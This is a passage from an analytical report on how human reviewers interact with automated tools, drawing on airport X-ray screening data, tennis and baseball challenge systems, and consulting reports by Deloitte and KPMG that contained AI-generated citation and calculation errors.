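Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, used 33,819 X-ray images of bags from checkpoints at a hub airport and the decisions more than 100 screeners had made about them. The researchers ran a detection program on the stored images and had an expert judge whether the screeners and the program had been right. The screeners never saw this program's output, and the paper does not report whether they had another aid at the time. The data can therefore be used to compare the screeners with the program, but not to study how screeners use such a program.

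| Expert's judgement | Both stopped the bag | Only the screener did | Only the program did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should be stopped | 7,448 | 339 | 840 | No figure |
| Harmless | 479 | 745 | 4,473 | 19,495 |

The main difference between the program and the screeners was that the program stopped bags more readily. Of the 8,627 bags that should have been stopped, the screeners cleared 840 (9.7%) and the program cleared 339 (3.9%). But the program also stopped 19.7% of the harmless bags, compared with 4.9% for the screeners. The screeners did slightly better on the usual measure of sensitivity, *d′* (2.96 against 2.61). The program did slightly better on the measure that Sterchi and colleagues recommend for X-ray images, *dₐ* with *s* at 0.5 (2.77 against 2.69).

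The table has no figure for prohibited items that both the screener and the program missed. Huang and colleagues count as correct all 19,495 bags that both cleared, but don't explain how closely the expert examined them. If the screener and the program missed items independently, both would have missed about 38 (840 × 339 ÷ 7,448). The true number is probably higher, because an item under a tangle of cables is hard for either to detect.

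This gap affects one of the paper's main results, a calculation that a combined system would have caught 100% of the prohibited items. In this system, the program's decision to stop a bag is final, and a person checks every bag the program clears. The result had to be 100% because the total includes only items that the screener or the program had caught.

The calculation also reuses decisions that screeners made when about a quarter of the bags should have been stopped. Only 1.6% of the bags that the program cleared should have been stopped. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so screeners who saw only the cleared bags would probably catch fewer than 339 of these items.

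A second proposed system clears bags without human review unless the program flags them, and a person decides about the flagged bags. The paper gives its detection rate as 96.1%, but that is correct only if screeners would stop all 8,288 prohibited items that the program flagged. In the recorded decisions, they cleared 840 of them. With those decisions, the system would have caught 7,448 of the 8,627 prohibited items, or 86.3%, which is worse than either the screeners or the program alone. Screeners would presumably have stopped some of those 840 items if they had seen the flags, but only a test in which they see them could establish how many.

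Most of the errors were also less serious than missing a bomb. Power banks accounted for 82% of the bags that screeners stopped, and cosmetics, liquids and lighters for most of the others. Rare items such as knives, tools and mercury made up 1.6%, and the program reported none of them. No eye-tracking data or other records show whether a screener overlooked a power bank or saw it and misjudged it. The average of 21 seconds per image is the total operating time divided by the number of images, so it does not measure how long anyone looked.

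### Tennis officials and automated correction

In professional tennis, officials first call whether a ball landed in or out, and their calls can then be overruled using a camera system called Hawk-Eye. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a call, and Hawk-Eye then shows on a large screen where the ball landed. If the official was wrong, the call changes in front of the whole crowd.

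Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied 698 men's matches, 109 of them from tournaments where players could not yet challenge calls. Hawk-Eye had recorded where the balls landed in all of these matches, whether or not anyone challenged the call. The researchers could therefore identify officials' mistakes with and without the threat of correction. For every 100 balls that landed within 10 centimetres of the line, they found these numbers of mistakes:

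| Mistake | No challenges | With challenges, before correction | With challenges, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball was out, official called it in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Ball was in, official called it out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

The shift was strongest closest to the line. When there were no challenges, officials wrongly called in about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line. With challenges, that share rose by 8.6 percentage points. For balls up to 20 millimetres inside the line, wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points. Both estimates allow for differences in speed, score and type of match.

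Almog and colleagues think this may be because the two mistakes have different consequences. When Hawk-Eye reverses an "in" call, the point is usually settled. But a wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

A simple calculation shows how this changes the mix of mistakes. Suppose an official considers a wrong "out" call *a* times as bad as a wrong "in" call. The official should then call a ball in whenever the probability that it was in is above

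1/(1 + *a*)

If wrong "in" and wrong "out" calls are equally bad, the official should call a ball in when it seems more than 50% likely to be in. If a wrong "out" call is one and a half times as bad, that threshold falls to 40%. For 100 balls that each seem 45% likely to be in, the lower threshold changes the official's calls from all out to all in, and the number of wrong calls rises from about 45 to about 55. The official sees and concentrates as well as before, but makes more mistakes in order to avoid the more embarrassing kind. A reviewer who accepts a doubtful AI result because overriding it carries more blame is reasoning in the same way.

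Officials also reacted to corrections during a match. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, they called more close balls in. They called fewer in after it reversed an "in" call, but this reaction was weaker. These patterns fit the explanation, but officials may also have been using the screen to learn where balls had landed.

The comparison between tournaments is not a randomised experiment either. When the researchers looked only at tournaments observed both with and without challenges, the shift was smaller and could have been due to chance.

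The tennis data show no overall sign that officials took less care because they expected the machine to fix their mistakes. When calls could be challenged, officials' initial error rate on balls near the line was an estimated 1.1 percentage points lower, though the difference could be due to chance. The improvement was larger for shots other than serves (2.3 points), perhaps because these are slower and closer attention helps more. But on serves within 20 millimetres of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 points.

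### Correction after a decision and advice before it

A tennis official cannot copy Hawk-Eye's verdict, because it appears only after the call. That rules out commission errors like those in the capsule experiments. The threat of correction can affect only how carefully officials watch and how much evidence they need for each call. A compliance reviewer who sees the AI's figure first can accept a wrong figure, and there may be no later step to catch the mistake.

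An office could have the reviewer decide first and the software then query decisions that look wrong, as in tennis. The first judgement would be independent of the tool, but the way the office handled queries could still influence it. If a queried approval led to a meeting with a manager and a queried rejection did not, reviewers would have a reason to reject more items. Some consequences would also be hard to reverse, because correcting the record would not give back the weeks a client had spent answering a mistaken objection.

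Major League Baseball introduced a similar challenge system in 2026. When a batter does not swing, the umpire has to call a strike if the pitch passed through an area called the strike zone, and a ball if it did not. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.1 million of these calls from 2015 to August 2026. It estimated where umpires placed the boundary between balls and strikes, and how sharply their calls changed across it. These measures correspond roughly to criterion and sensitivity.

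In 2026, the boundary between pitches that umpires called strikes and pitches they called balls moved inwards by more than the earlier trend predicted, while its sharpness stayed on trend. As a result, umpires called fewer wrong strikes but not fewer wrong balls. For four-seam fastballs, the most common pitch, they called strikes on 25% of pitches just outside the zone, down from an average of 42% in earlier seasons. They called balls on about 15% of pitches just inside it, the same as before. For changeups, which are slower, wrong strikes fell by half, but wrong balls rose from 13% to 18%.

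The league redefined the strike zone in the same season, so challenges may not have caused all the shift. Lee and colleagues also judged every season by the 2026 zone, so some earlier "mistakes" may have been acceptable at the time.

Individual corrections seem to have had short-lived effects. After a challenge changed a call from ball to strike, the umpire called a wider zone on that edge for the rest of the game. The researchers could not detect this change at the start of the umpire's next game, although they could have missed a small effect. An office that wants reviewers to learn from occasional corrections may have to repeat them.

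### Deloitte's review of a welfare system

Case reports usually begin with one mistake that somebody noticed, whereas the sports researchers had measurements of almost every ball. Finding out how the mistake got through means working backwards from letters and public statements.

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which enforces the obligations of people on welfare. This was a compliance review because Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the law and the department's policies. The known AI errors were in the references and the summary of a court case in Deloitte's report, not in its conclusions about the code.

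Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance released in *FOI 25-26/084*. Near the end of the project, staff used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own AI tool to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format citations. They gave the tools a full list of sources and the draft citations. Staff then reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

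More letters are in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* and in another release, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI*. Together with the department's web page for the report, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), they allow a partial reconstruction of who checked the report:

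| When | Who could have caught the errors | What is known about the check |
|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | Deloitte's project team | It reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors |
| 1–4 July 2025 | The department | It had proposed these dates for comments on the draft; what it checked is unknown |
| August 2025 | A welfare academic and a journalist | They questioned several references, and a legal scholar confirmed that two works cited under the scholar's name did not exist |
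| By 26 September 2025 | A separate review under Deloitte's chief risk officer | It led to corrections to citations and the court case summary |
| 3 February 2026 | Unknown | The department published a further corrected version |

A citation to an invented book is strong evidence of reduced checking. Anyone who searched for the book would have found nothing, so either nobody searched or someone kept the reference after failing to find it. Staff could also have compared the finished citations with the list of sources they had given the tools, which would have exposed any invented title not on that list.

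The errors in the court case summary are harder to classify because the released letters do not show whether a reviewer never opened the judgment or read it and did not notice that the summary had changed its meaning.

Deloitte's statements are also hard to reconcile. In its September letter, Deloitte described a review that caught some errors. In an apology to the department on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements could be true if staff reviewed the output but skipped some required steps. According to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), the department's secretary, Natalie James, believed that Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output. This supports the view that checking was reduced, but it is the client's understanding of an internal process, not a finding about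 who opened which source.

The department may have been at a disadvantage as a second reviewer. It had agreed to the use of AI to analyse code, but Deloitte acknowledged it had not followed its policy on telling clients about AI use. A civil servant who assumes that a person compiled the references will look for wrong page numbers rather than nonexistent books. Deloitte repaid about A$98,000 of its A$440,000 fee.

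### Other reports with AI errors

In a similar case in Canada, the inquiry ended before anyone established the cause. Deloitte wrote a report for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador on its shortage of nurses and doctors. The report cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers, as Paoli (2025) reported in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. In May 2026 the province's accountancy regulator replied to a complaint that it could not investigate, because the province's contract was with Deloitte Inc. and not Deloitte LLP, according to Canadian Accountant.

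The government's public account is not independent evidence either. *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reports internal emails showing that Deloitte helped write the government's response to the newspaper investigating the report.

In October 2026, Western Australia's government asked Deloitte for a refund on a A$166,000 study of plans to merge three universities. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* that Deloitte had disclosed using generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. A Reddit post pointed out nonexistent references, which Deloitte called minor errors. Journalists at *Guardian Australia* later found wrong totals in the appendix, including a total of A$399 million for two costs that added up to A$659 million.

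The errors in the references and the totals may have different causes. Deloitte did not list calculation among its uses of AI, so the wrong total could have come from a spreadsheet or a typing mistake. A reviewer could have found it by adding two numbers, which suggests that nobody repeated the sum. The government said it had been told that the errors did not change the study's findings.

*A report on the benefits of AI* (Moon, 2026) covers a similar case, in which an investigation found many AI-made errors in a paper KPMG had published about the advantages of AI. The Canadian, Western Australian and KPMG documents are relevant because the firms involved also carry out audits, and auditors also check references and totals. None of the documents was an audit of company accounts, and they can't show how often the firms' auditors make the same mistakes.

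### Mistakes that somebody found

All of these failures became public because someone outside the firm could check them. Anyone can search for a book title or add two costs, but far fewer people can tell whether an estimate of future savings is reasonable, and outsiders rarely see an audit file. The known cases are therefore a poor sample of the mistakes that reviewers miss.

Publicly reported cases are particularly misleading about how many errors come from too little checking and how many from misreading. Suppose consultants write 1,000 reports with AI. In 50, nobody has checked an invented reference, and in another 50, a reviewer has read the right source but misunderstood it. If outsiders discover 40% of the invented references and 2% of the misunderstandings, the public will hear about 20 reports with invented references and one with a misunderstood source. Readers of the news would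 conclude that firms just need to make their staff check more, although that would prevent only half of the failures.

The tennis records show this distortion. Players' challenges corrected 34% of the wrong "in" calls on balls near the line but only 22% of the wrong "out" calls. Someone who saw only the corrected mistakes would think that three in five mistakes were wrong "in" calls, when the two kinds were about equally common. Baseball players also leave many mistakes unchallenged. When an umpire's call on a pitch was wrong by one to three inches and the batting side could have won a challenge, that side challenged only about 19–30% of the time.

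Finding one error also prompts checks that uncover others. Journalists examined the totals in the Western Australian study after readers had found invented references, and a report without such an obvious fault might never have been checked so closely. After the welfare case, Australia's Department of Finance asked Deloitte what it had done to make sure that similar errors did not remain undetected in other work, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report*. By December 2025 the department was also asking other government clients about their concerns and reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Clients can report only the problems they have noticed, so their answers would be incomplete too.

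### Surveys, restatements and inspections

Interviews and surveys can uncover practices that leave no record, such as the unauthorised use of AI tools reported in Thomson Reuters' survey. They can also show what auditors worry about, as Caseware's survey did. But auditors can't report mistakes they didn't notice, and those who skipped a check have reasons not to mention it, so neither survey can be used to calculate an error rate.

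Audit researchers often use restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published, as a sign of errors that auditors missed. A fall in restatements after an audit firm adopts AI could mean that its auditors catch more errors before publication. It could also mean that the auditors and the company's managers trust the same kind of tool, so fewer errors are ever found. Audit firms that adopt AI early may also have larger clients with better records, in which case they would have had fewer restatements anyway.

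Regulators' inspectors can open an audit file without waiting for a mistake to surface. If they choose riskier audits, though, the share with faults will be higher than in the profession as a whole. They may also criticise an auditor for gathering too little evidence even though the accounts were right. A signed file also doesn't show which sources the auditor opened before accepting a tool's result.
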